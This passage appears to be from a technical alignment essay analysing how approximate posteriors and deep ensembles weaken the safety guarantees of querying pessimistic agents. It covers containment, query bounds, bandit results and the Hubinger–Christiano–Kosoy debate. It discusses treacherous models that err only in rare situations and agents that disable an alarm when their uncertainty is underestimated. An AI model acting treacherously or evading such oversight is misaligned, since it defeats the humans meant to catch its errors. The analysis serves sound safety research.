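The condition is one-sided, since too much weight on the true model does no harm. But any model might be the true one, so an approximation is sure to meet the condition only if $q(\nu) \ge c\,p(\nu)$ for every model. Equivalently, $q$ must be a mixture of the exact posterior, with weight $c$, and any other distribution, with weight $1-c$. With $c = 0.01$, 99% of the approximate posterior could be arbitrary and containment would still hold. But containment isn't guaranteed for an approximation that is nearly perfect overall and gives one model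 far too little weight.

### Small average error is not enough

Approximation methods usually control an average error. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Variational methods minimize the version that averages over $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_\nu q(\nu)\,\log\frac{q(\nu)}{p(\nu)}$$

Suppose the true model has an exact weight of 0.01, and an approximation deletes it and divides the other weights by 0.99 so that they again sum to one. The deleted model adds nothing to the divergence because its $q$ is zero. Every remaining ratio $q/p$ is 1/0.99, so the divergence is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The approximation is excellent by this measure even though it excludes the true model.

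The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over $p$ and is infinite if $q$ gives zero weight to a model that has positive weight under $p$. But if the divergence may be as large as $\epsilon$, a model of small weight $p$ can still fall to a weight of about $p\,e^{-(1+\epsilon/p)}$.

| Limit on the error | Lowest approximate weight of a true model whose exact weight is 0.01 |
|---|---|
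| KL(q‖p) at most 0.0101 nats | 0 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 0 |
| KL(p‖q) at most 0.1 nats | 0.00000017 |
| Every model keeps at least half its exact weight | 0.005 |

For an exact weight of 0.001, the limit of 0.1 nats on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ would allow a fall to about $10^{-47}$.

Top sets contain models with much lower weights than these. At the travel agency, any model with a weight above $10^{-14}$ belonged to the top set. Deleting one with a weight of $10^{-13}$ changes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ by $10^{-13}$ nats, which is much less than the rounding error in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network training. Minimizing this divergence therefore does practically nothing to keep such a model in $q$.

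### Good forecasts can hide a missing model

Developers often judge an approximate posterior by its calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose an approximation is exact except that it deletes the zero-reward variant $\mu_E$ and adds its weight to the true environment $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models give every observation $x$ the same probability, so

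$$p(\mu)\,\mu(x) + p(\mu_E)\,\mu_E(x) = \left[p(\mu) + p(\mu_E)\right]\mu(x)$$

The left side is the two models' contribution to the exact Bayes mixture, and the right side is the same contribution after the deletion. The forecasts are identical on past data and on any new data in which $E$ does not occur, so calibration and every other score based on these forecasts are identical too.

The two posteriors differ only in what they predict after $E$. If $E$ is disabling an alarm, a plan that disables it has a worst-case value of zero under the exact posterior. Without the variant, its worst-case value might be 0.9, and the agent might carry it out. Good calibration on past data is therefore no evidence that the agent will respect precedent. A developer could test for one event by giving the models an invented history in which the alarm is off and checking whether any predicts zero reward, but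 this method covers only events that someone has thought of.

The imitator has the same problem with any two policies that have agreed in every situation so far. If the demonstrator's policy and a rival differ only on icy ramps, and no ramp has yet been icy, an approximation can move all of the true policy's posterior weight to the rival without changing any past forecast.

Containment doesn't require good calibration either. The approximation that was 99% rubbish could make terrible forecasts and still keep the true model in the top set.

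### Too much weight on the wrong models

Containment does not bound how often the agent asks. Suppose the delivery robot's two demonstrator models start with equal weights, and the true model gives the ramp probability 0.7 while its rival gives it 0.4. The robot asks with probability 0.3 at each step, as before. Each answer divides the rival's relative weight by a geometric average of about 1.2. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the rival therefore leaves the top set after roughly 175 answers, or nearly 600 steps, and the robot stops asking.

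An approximation that keeps the rival's weight at or above α keeps the true policy in the top set just as well. But the robot then asks with probability 0.3 at every step forever, or about 300,000 times in the first million steps. The sum of cubed query probabilities grows without limit, so the limited-querying guarantee fails. The minimum weight causes this failure only because it is at least α. If it were well below $\alpha\,q(\pi^d)$, the rival could drop out of the top set.

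Both guarantees survive if the error stays within fixed factors in both directions, so that $c\,p(\nu) \le q(\nu) \le C\,p(\nu)$ for every model at every step. To see this, pick a small number $s$. The exact weight of the truth stays above $s$ forever, except with probability at most $s/w$. While it does, every model in the approximate top set has

$$q(\nu) \ge \alpha\,q(\pi^d) \ge \alpha\,c\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\nu) \ge \alpha' = \frac{\alpha\,c\,s}{C}$$

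Each of these models would therefore be in an exact top set with the smaller parameter $\alpha'$. This larger set disagrees at least as much as the smaller one, and the original proof bounds the larger set's disagreement on the steps where the demonstrator answers. So the sum of cubed query probabilities has a finite expected value as long as the truth's weight stays above $s$, with $\alpha'$ replacing $\alpha$ in the bound. The result also holds for a method that refits the posterior from scratch after each batch of data, because the proof tracks only the exact posterior over time.

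Tolerating approximation error makes the bound much larger. If the approximation is never wrong by more than a factor of two and $s = w/100$, then $\alpha' = \alpha w/400$. The bound still implies that queries become rarer over time.

### Errors that accumulate

Some methods update the previous approximation instead of refitting it, so each error carries over to the next step. Suppose the update after each of the demonstrator's answers can leave the true policy with 1% less weight than an exact update would. After $n$ answers, the fraction $c$ may be as low as $0.99^n$. That is 0.0075 after 487 answers, the average number at the travel agency, and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after 2,000. By then the limit $\alpha/(c\,w)$ exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing.

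Errors that shrink fast enough do not have this effect. If each update from the second onward loses at most a share $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the update's number, the product of the remaining shares never falls below one half. If each loses a share $1/n$ instead, the product after $n$ updates is $1/n$, which tends to zero. Containment for all time therefore needs errors with a finite total, unless they cancel out, which is unlikely when the method is systematically too narrow.

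Errors can also accumulate through the agent's own choices. A wrong posterior changes what the agent does, which changes the data it receives and so its next posterior. Researchers have studied this feedback mainly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees a random reward only from the arm it chose. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. The average loss per step shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, but not if regret grows linearly.

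In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one model from its posterior and picks the arm that is best in that model. Cohen and Hutter based their agent's query rule on this method. With exact posteriors, Thompson sampling's regret in standard settings grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

### Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sublinear if the approximation error stays below a constant at every step. They measured error by a family of divergences with an adjustable order, written here as $r$ because α already has another meaning:

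$$D_r(p, q) = \frac{1 - \int p(x)^r\,q(x)^{1-r}\,dx}{r(1-r)}$$

This divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ as $r$ approaches 0 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ as $r$ approaches 1. Approximations that minimize a low-order divergence tend to fit the posterior's largest peak, while those that minimize a high-order one tend to cover the whole posterior.

Their first theorem covers orders above 0 and a two-armed bandit in which arm 1 is better. For any error limit, some approximation stays within it but still makes the learner pick arm 2 with at least a fixed probability at every step. They build it by dividing the posterior density by a constant wherever arm 1 is better and moving the removed probability to where arm 2 is better. With $r = 1$ and a limit of 0.1 nats, the learner can pick the wrong arm about 9.5% of the time forever. Regret is linear even if the learner uses this approximation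 in only a tenth of the steps and chooses perfectly in the rest.

The second theorem covers orders below 1, and its approximation explores too little. It deletes every model in which arm 1 is better, so the learner always pulls arm 2. Phan and colleagues chose a prior under which rewards from arm 2 carry no information about which arm is better. If the exact posterior starts with a 99% belief that arm 2 is better, it keeps that belief forever, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ stays at $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01 nats. This is the deletion example above, except that the learner never receives the data that would raise the deleted models' weight, so the divergence never grows.

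A simulation showed both kinds of failure. Arm 1 had a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 had a mean reward of 0.5, but their prior means were 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One approximation multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and another multiplied them by 0.3. The table gives the probability that Thompson sampling tries the better arm, calculated from these numbers.

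| | Exact posterior | Too wide (× 4.5) | Too narrow (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.00008 |
| After learning exactly what arm 2 pays, with arm 1 still untried | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.004 |

Averaged over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, both approximations had more regret than exact sampling. The wide one kept exploring when it no longer needed to, although the exact posterior given its data ended up concentrated on the right answer. The narrow one mostly pulled arm 2, and after 100 steps the exact posterior given its data still left it uncertain which arm was better.

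Phan and colleagues then added forced exploration, in which the learner pulls a random arm at step $t$ with a probability, such as $1/t$, that falls to zero but has an infinite sum over all steps. They prove in their third theorem that this makes regret sublinear for orders of 0 or below, however large the constant error limit is, under standard assumptions about the prior and rewards. Repeatedly trying every arm forces the exact posterior to concentrate on the best arm, and an approximation within the limit must then concentrate there too. Their first theorem rules out this fix for orders above 0.

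In the simulation, forced exploration at rate $1/t$ lowered regret for the narrow approximation and a two-model ensemble, but not for the wide approximation. It also helped a variational approximation and a five-model ensemble on a 50-armed bandit over 3,000 steps.

To find the source of the poor performance, Phan and colleagues had one method collect the data and another choose the actions. The approximations that explored too little did much better with data collected by exact sampling. Exact sampling did about as badly as those approximations when it had to use their data, so most of the damage came from the learner's failure to collect the data it needed.

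### Limiting the error in two directions

*Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) also found that limiting the KL divergence in only one direction can leave regret linear, and proposed limiting it in both. Containment needs more than limits in both directions, because the approximation in the table that cut the truth's weight from 0.01 to 0.00000017 has a $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ of 0.1 nats and a $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ of only 0.01.

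In *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) later used stronger divergences to study bandits in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its known features. They required one divergence of order above 1 and another of order below 0 to stay within a limit, which may be any finite number. With $d$ features, the regret of Thompson sampling then grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate as with exact inference.

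The constants get worse. One depends on the chance that a sample overshoots the current estimate by a set amount in a given direction. These overshoots make the learner try uncertain options. For an exact Gaussian posterior, the chance is 0.16. With $r = 2$ and a limit of 1, the theorem guarantees only 0.008. The bound contains the inverse of this chance, so that part of the bound grows 19-fold. Huang, Lam and Zhang also proved that a limit on a single divergence of positive order can leave regret linear.

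Their regret theorem doesn't apply to pessimistic agents, but the inequalities behind it do, since they concern only $p$ and $q$. If the divergences of orders 2 and −1 are both at most $\epsilon$, every model satisfies

$$q(\nu) \ge \frac{p(\nu)^2}{1+2\epsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(\nu) \le \sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,p(\nu)}$$

By the first inequality, the true policy can leave the top set only if its exact weight falls below $\sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,\alpha}$, so the risk is at most $\sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,\alpha}/w$. For the travel agency, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 6%. Lowering α from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-20}$ would reduce it to 0.006%. By the second inequality, a discarded model's approximate weight must approach zero as its exact weight does. Together, the two inequalities can replace the fixed factors $c$ and $C$ in the argument about querying, with $\alpha' = \alpha^2 s^4/(1+2\epsilon)^3$.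 Both guarantees therefore still hold when the two divergences are limited, but with far worse constants. Checking those limits directly would require the exact posterior, which the approximation was meant to replace.

Another approach compares what exact and approximate learners do, instead of their weights. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, used a transformer that its developers had trained on synthetic datasets to output approximately Bayesian predictions. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the largest total variation distance, over all possible histories, between the action probabilities of the exact and approximate methods at step $t$. Tan and colleagues proved that approximation adds at most

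$$2B_R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon_t$$

to the regret, where $2B_R$ limits the expected difference in reward between any two actions. The factor $T-t+1$ is the number of steps left, because one different action can change all the data that follow. If $\epsilon_t$ is always 0.001, the bound allows a loss on half of all steps by step 1,000, and it says nothing at all by step 2,000.

The same argument works as a proof for the imitator. If an exact and an approximate imitator run on the same random numbers, and their probabilities of acting and asking differ by at most $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, the chance that their histories ever diverge is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. Approximation can change the probability of any event by no more than this sum. Keeping the sum below 1% over the travel agency's 32,768 steps would allow an average error of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per step.

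These are worst cases, and learners often do better. *PFN-TS* had the best average rank among the methods compared on nonlinear benchmarks. In *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a similar network had only slightly more regret than Thompson sampling from the exact posterior, even in 16 dimensions. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that in other cases the wrong posterior and the feedback it causes can greatly reduce performance. But we cannot tell from average regret whether an agent kept a model with a weight of $10^{-13}$.

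### An imitator that stops asking

An overconfident imitator resembles the learner that never pulls the better arm. Suppose the true policy has an exact posterior weight of 0.01, the approximation drops that policy, and the remaining models always agree. By definition, the imitator then never queries, so it gets no new data. The true policy's exact weight stays at 0.01, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ stays at 0.01 nats. An engineer who could monitor the approximation error and the query rate would see a small, stable error and no queries, just as if the imitator had finished learning.

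Milder overconfidence slows learning. In the earlier example of the robot at the ramp, adding a third model raised the chance of a query from 0.3 to 0.65. If that model were true and the approximation dropped it, the robot would get the answers that could restore the model less than half as often.

A posterior that is too wide is easier to recover from than one that is too narrow. If it is too wide, the imitator asks too often, but every answer is useful data, and a developer who later finds a better approximation can apply it to the whole record. An overconfident imitator asks too rarely, so its record is short and may lack the situations in which it was wrong.

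The reward-seeking agent continues to learn about the results of its own actions even when it does not query the mentor. But if its approximate posterior wrongly favors world-models in which the mentor's plan earns less than its own, it will seldom query, and its own actions may reveal nothing about what the mentor's plan would earn. The mentor is then like the untried arm in Phan and colleagues' second theorem, and the agent could lose its guarantee of eventually doing at least as well as the mentor. The bandit result is only an analogy here, because it assumes that the learner can pull the same arms repeatedly under unchanging conditions, which Cohen and Hutter do not assume.

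*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) helps explain why approximation makes guarantees harder to prove. With exact Thompson sampling, the sampled model and the true function have the same posterior distribution, so a proof about expected regret only has to bound the model's error at the option the learner chose. With approximate sampling, the proof must also bound the error at the best option, which the learner may never have tried.

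### Forced queries

A possible repair is to force exploration. At step $t$ the agent asks the mentor with some small probability $f_t$ even if its models agree, and otherwise follows its usual rule. As in the bandit theorem, $f_t$ falls to zero but has an infinite sum. A bandit learner explores by pulling a random arm, and random actions could be disastrous outside a bandit problem. Here the mentor chooses the action, so a forced query is as safe as the mentor.

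| Probability of a forced query at step t | Expected forced queries in a million steps | Expected number in a situation that arises once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14 | 0.014 |
| 50/t (at most 1) | 545 | 0.5 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 2 |

The cubes of all three probabilities have a finite sum, so forced queries alone would not break the limited-querying guarantee.

For the imitator, the repair relies on the fact that deleting a model causes a larger error when the model has more weight in the exact posterior. If the approximation $q$ deletes a model with weight $w$ in the exact posterior $p$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at least $-\log(1-w)$ nats. As the mentor's answers raise the true model's exact weight from 0.01 to 0.99, this minimum rises from 0.01 to 4.6 nats. An approximation that must stay within 0.1 nats therefore cannot leave out the true model once its exact weight passes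 9.5%. The method must also be able to restore a deleted model, for instance by refitting the posterior to all the data, because an ordinary update leaves a zero weight at zero.

Whether the exact weight of the truth rises depends on where the wrong models differ from it. If a wrong model disagrees noticeably with the demonstrator on a steady share of steps, forced queries will eventually eliminate it, because the expected number of forced queries on those steps is infinite. Forced queries are much less useful against a model that errs only in rare situations. With a forced rate of $1/t$, an error that appears once in 1,000 steps will probably not coincide with any forced query in the first million steps. If a treacherous model errs only once, at step 500,000, the chance of a forced query at that step is one in 500,000.

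Forced queries do not correct a posterior that is too wide. If the approximation keeps a rival's weight above α regardless of the data, more answers cannot remove the rival. More answers also cannot restore a missing zero-reward variant, because its weight relative to the true environment stays at $c_E$ until the event happens. If $c_E = 0.001$, the penalty for deleting the variant never exceeds 0.001 nats, even after a million answers from the mentor.

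Bandit theorems also guarantee less than containment requires. A learner with sublinear regret may make a thousand serious mistakes in its first million steps, as long as mistakes become rarer over time. Containment has to hold at every step, because a query made after an irreversible mistake is too late. With a forced rate of $1/t$, there is a 10% chance that no forced query occurs between step 1,000 and step 10,000. An overconfident agent would then act for 9,000 steps without correction.

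## Deep ensembles as the set of plausible models

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same kind of network several times on the same data, starting each time from different random parameters. In each run, gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the parameters, each meant to reduce error on a batch of training examples, until the network fits the data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) dates the method to 2017 and describes it as a simple but effective approximation to Bayesian inference.

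An imitator could use such an ensemble in place of its top set, and take each action with the lowest probability that any network gives it. Suppose five networks put the probability of taking the ramp at 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the rest on the stairs. The robot takes the ramp with probability 0.4 and the stairs with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. Adding a network can lower these minimums but never raise them, so it never makes the imitator less likely to ask. For the reward-seeking agent, each network would be a world-model, and the agent would score a plan by the lowest value that any network predicts for it. The agent would need a second ensemble to model the mentor.

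Researchers usually measure disagreement differently, by subtracting the average entropy of the members' forecasts from the entropy of their average forecast. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. In the earlier example, one model gave the ramp 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1, so the imitator asked with probability 0.8. The average forecast has an entropy of 0.693 nats and each model's forecast has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the disagreement by this measure is 0.368 nats. Both measures are zero when all the members agree.

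### Members without weights

An ordinary ensemble weights every member equally, so the imitator's caution depends only on the number of networks, not on α. With five networks, each has weight 0.2, so any α up to 0.2 admits all five, and lowering α to $10^{-14}$ does not make the imitator more cautious.

Equal weights also provide no rule for discarding a member. Exact Bayesian updating eventually removes a model with a small but persistent error. In an ensemble, the resulting disagreement disappears only if retraining on new data makes the members' predictions converge. If their random initializations leave a gap of 0.02 between their predictions at every step, the imitator queries on 2% of steps forever, and the limited-querying guarantee fails.

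Deep ensembles have no natural rule for when to stop searching for models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm works through its list until the remaining prior weight is too small to matter. But if five training runs end at similar networks, that does not bound the weight of the models that training did not find.

### How many members it takes to include an unlikely model

Suppose training were perfect, in the sense that each network was an independent draw from the exact posterior. An ensemble of $M$ networks would then include a model of weight $p$ with probability

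$$1-(1-p)^M$$

| Number of draws | Chance of including a model of weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 | Weight $10^{-6}$ | Smallest weight with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.0005% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 0.005% | 0.058 |
| 720 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.004 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0.000003 |

A 95% chance of drawing a model of weight $p$ at least once requires about $3/p$ draws when $p$ is small. A weight of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires about three million networks, and the α of $10^{-14}$ that Cohen and colleagues used for the travel agency requires about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

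The ensemble also has to contain the true model at every step. If the true model has half the posterior weight, five draws miss it one time in 32. If the developers retrain the ensemble from scratch 100 times while the weight stays at one half, the probability that every ensemble contains the true model is only 4%. With 50 networks this risk would be negligible, but a large ensemble helps only once the true model already has substantial weight.

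The imitator often doesn't need the true model in its ensemble. At a given step, it needs one member that gives a dangerous action a probability no higher than the true policy does. If $F$ is the combined posterior weight of all models that meet this condition, the ensemble includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-F)^M$. In familiar situations $F$ may well be large, because many models give dangerous actions about as little probability as the true model does. In Christiano's example of the fatal decision, only the true model avoids the catastrophic action, so $F$ equals its weight and the ensemble is no more likely to meet the condition than to include the true model.

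The reward-seeking agent is harder to protect because the weight of the zero-reward variant for an event $E$ is only $c_E$ times that of the true environment. If $c_E = 0.001$, the agent needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of including that variant, even after all other rivals have lost their weight. Variants for broader events that include $E$ would also protect the agent, but each of them also has a small weight.

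With exact draws, the sampling limit would make an ensemble too narrow but never too wide, so it would at least not cause endless queries. A rival of weight $p$ appears in an ensemble of $M$ draws with probability at most $Mp$, so the queries it causes die out as its weight falls to zero.

### The argument over separately trained networks

Whether real training resembles such draws was disputed soon after the imitator was announced. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made much the same comparison as Christiano, likening gradient descent to a procedure that finds the single most probable model under a prior that favors simple models. He thought it would be very difficult to turn such a procedure into one that returns the several most probable models.

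Kosoy answered that random starting points, or noise added during training, might supply them. Developers could also evolve a population of networks and check how well its members agree, or take a confidence measure from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes an infinitely wide network with random parameters. Kosoy acknowledged that such methods would have no formal guarantees.

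Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave very similarly. Large networks have low variance, meaning that a new random initialization changes their predictions little. Hubinger expected the variance to keep falling as networks grew. If so, the members of an ensemble would disagree less as they became more capable.

Christiano objected to the amount of computation required, since he expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's query rule would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by roughly ε/δ, the weight of treacherous models relative to the true one. A ratio of 100 would be demanding but possible, while the ratio of about $10^{30}$ that Christiano feared would be impossible. Kosoy responded that an efficient algorithm could probably still consider several plausible hypotheses. Christiano asked whether anyone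 knew how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy had several ideas but no solution, and added that the algorithm can miss some hypotheses as long as it finds the true one.

Cohen raised a more basic concern, that the imitator's safety rests on error bounds and neural networks "don't have those." Cohen suggested that gated linear networks, a different kind of learning system that does have such bounds, might be a safer building block.

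### Does gradient descent draw from the posterior?

If training found only the most probable model, networks from different random starts would all compute nearly the same function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, put this to a test by training one small network a million times. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard form that uses random batches of data.)

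The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network had labeled them all correctly. Mingard and colleagues then recorded its labels on 100 other images and treated each pattern of labels as a separate function. There are $2^{100}$ possible patterns, about $10^{30}$. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

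Training returned many different functions, at roughly the rates the posterior predicts. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The two probabilities for a common function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This is good evidence for Kosoy's proposal and against the idea that training always finds one most probable function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported similar agreement for networks that learned logical functions, along with some possible signs of divergence. Mingard and colleagues extended the comparison to images of clothing, film reviews and radar readings, and found strong or fairly good correlations.

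But a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. A five-member ensemble would usually consist entirely of these, and the imitator's guarantee depends on the less probable functions. About 400 of the posterior samples were functions that no training run had found. That may be chance, since a function expected to appear once in a million runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. The rarest functions cannot be compared this way. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that training follows the posterior over the whole range.

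In the terms used earlier for posterior error, the experiment suggests that training keeps the weights of common functions within a factor $c$ of about 0.1. It does not estimate $c$ for a model of weight $10^{-13}$. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, and the experiment counts two networks as one function if they agree on 100 handwritten digits, even if they disagree on other inputs.

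### Disagreement set by the starting values

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, worked out exactly how an ensemble's disagreement relates to the posterior in a simple case. The models are linear, have more parameters than data points, and learn from data without noise. Many parameter settings then fit perfectly, and gradient descent stops at one that depends on where it started. If $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random starting values and $\tau$ is the scale of the prior, the variances of the predictions for an input $x$ are

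$$\text{ensemble: } \sigma_0^2\,\|P x\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{exact posterior: } \tau^2\,\|P x\|^2$$

Here $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. The ensemble's members therefore disagree in the right places, but the amount of disagreement depends on the scale of their starting values, which engineers usually choose to make training work well. If that scale is a tenth of the prior's, the ensemble shows 1% of the true variance, and if it is ten times the prior's, the ensemble shows 100 times the true variance. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 parameters and 20 data points, and the typical error was 1.9%.

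If $\sigma_0$ equals $\tau$, each trained model is an exact posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues used the same general kind of distribution for their starting values and their prior, which may partly explain the close agreement. The formula applies only to linear models, so setting $\sigma_0 = \tau$ does not guarantee exact posterior samples for an ordinary network. But the formula does show that two ensembles trained on identical data can have very different query rates because of the choice of $\sigma_0$, which is unrelated to the evidence.

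### Fifty networks against the best available posterior

Izmailov and colleagues compared ensembles with the posterior of a real image classifier, a 20-layer network that learned to sort small photographs into ten classes from 40,960 examples. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameter setting as a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The particle travels a long way between samples, so successive samples differ. Three separate runs, called chains, produced 720 samples and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

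Izmailov and colleagues then compared the average forecast of these samples with that of 50 separately trained networks. They measured how often the two forecasts ranked the same class first and the average total variation distance between them over the test images. To check the reference itself, they compared one chain with the other two.

| Compared with the reference | Single network | Ensemble of 50 | One chain against the others |
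|---|---|---|---|
| Same top class, ordinary images | 85.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Total variation distance, ordinary images | 0.190 | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| Same top class, corrupted images | 72.0% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Total variation distance, corrupted images | 0.334 | 0.220 | 0.133 |

The ensemble matches the reference much more closely than a single network does, and more closely than a standard variational approximation. The match is worse on corrupted images, which differ from the training data and so resemble the situations in which an agent most needs to ask.

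These distances are much larger than the average error of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per step that the earlier coupling argument allowed over the travel agency's run. The numbers are not directly comparable, because that argument concerned an agent's probabilities of acting and asking, while the classifier study measured average forecasts. Still, even two parts of the reference sample differ from each other by 0.074.

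The ensemble's forecasts on ordinary images were more confident than the reference's, which is the kind of error that threatens containment. Yet the ensemble was among the best-calibrated methods. The reference was slightly more accurate on ordinary images (89.6% against 88.5%), but the ensemble was much more accurate on corrupted images (77% against 71%). A developer who chose between them by calibration, or by accuracy on corrupted images, would have picked the ensemble, even though it matched the posterior less closely.

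Comparing averages also doesn't show how a minimum would behave. For some test images, the sampled networks switched between giving the correct class a probability near one and a probability near zero. The average of such forecasts can be well calibrated, but an imitator that took the minimum over all 720 samples would almost always ask about those images. Faithful sampling from a network's posterior might therefore produce far more queries than an ensemble does, and the study doesn't show how quickly they would become rare.

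The reference samples may also be incomplete. Izmailov and colleagues saw no evidence of this in the predictions, but the chains had clearly not covered the same parameter settings. They point out that a sampler can always miss regions that hold most of the posterior. Even if the 720 samples were independent and exact, they would have a 49% chance of missing a model with a posterior weight of 0.001.

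Samplers that need less computation follow gradients from small batches of data and add noise. The best of these came closer to the reference than the ensemble, with a distance of 0.099 on ordinary images. But Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that ensembles usually give better accuracy and uncertainty estimates when training time is not a concern. They attribute this to the samplers' lack of diversity, and they obtained more varied samples by writing each parameter matrix as a product of several matrices. An ensemble's good record in practice thus comes partly from the variety of its members, which is useful for a query rule but is not the same as being close to the posterior.

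### Pushing the members apart

Independent training runs may find similar networks. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) addresses this by training the networks together and adding a repulsion term to each one's updates, chosen so that the whole group moves toward the exact posterior. Pushing the parameter values apart doesn't always make the networks behave differently, because two very different settings can compute the same function. The paper therefore also applies the repulsion to the networks' predictions.

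In a test with one input and one output, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was again the reference. Ordinary ensembles showed too little uncertainty, especially in the gap between two groups of data points, where many curves fit equally well. The methods with repulsion between functions came closer to the reference. For an imitator, such a gap is a situation that lies between familiar ones but is unlike any in which the demonstrator has acted.

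*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) puts ensembles and variational inference into one theory. A single network's loss has many local minima, so the paper optimizes over probability distributions on parameter settings instead. The average loss is linear in the distribution, so an equal mixture of two distributions has exactly the average of their losses. Finding the best distribution is therefore a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

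An ordinary ensemble is trained only for low loss. By that standard, every distribution over perfectly fitting networks is equally good, so the starting values determine how spread out the result is, as in Young's formula. A Bayesian objective adds a penalty for moving away from the prior, which makes the exact posterior the best distribution. Wild and colleagues used the theory to design ensembles whose members interact, and proved that these converge to a well-defined optimum.

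Convergence results of this kind are the closest ensembles come to the error bounds that Cohen found missing, but they don't provide containment. A finite set of networks cannot equal a continuous posterior, and the sampling limit applies even when each member is an ideal draw. Containment would require a lower bound on the weight of every model that might be true, but an ensemble gives zero weight to any model that is not a member.

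### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Hubinger's prediction about large networks has held up well in later experiments. Kirsch observed that the average of $M$ independent predictions has $1/M$ of the variance of one prediction, so if each member of an ensemble is itself the average of a smaller ensemble, the members must agree more as the smaller ensembles grow. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and measured the disagreement between group averages on pictures of house numbers, which did not appear in the training data. The disagreement fell steadily as the groups grew.

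Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits, making the networks wider each time. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the wider networks disagreed less, both on ordinary digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers, where they had no basis for agreement. Kirsch suggests this is because a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

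*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found the same collapse in simple networks and could not explain it. The paper proposes biasing different members toward different answers, so that they disagree unless the data outweigh the bias. With this change, uncertainty fell with more data and rose with more complex models, as expected, and performance did not drop. It is unclear whether the remedy works beyond simple networks.

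An ensemble whose members disagree less can still distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In Kirsch's experiment with digits, wider networks were slightly better at recognizing clothing as unfamiliar, because disagreement shrank on familiar images too. A system that sends its most uncertain 5% of cases to a human would be unaffected, because it only needs to rank cases correctly. The imitator would query less, because its query probability is the disagreement itself. If wider networks show a tenth of the disagreement everywhere, the imitator queries a tenth as often.

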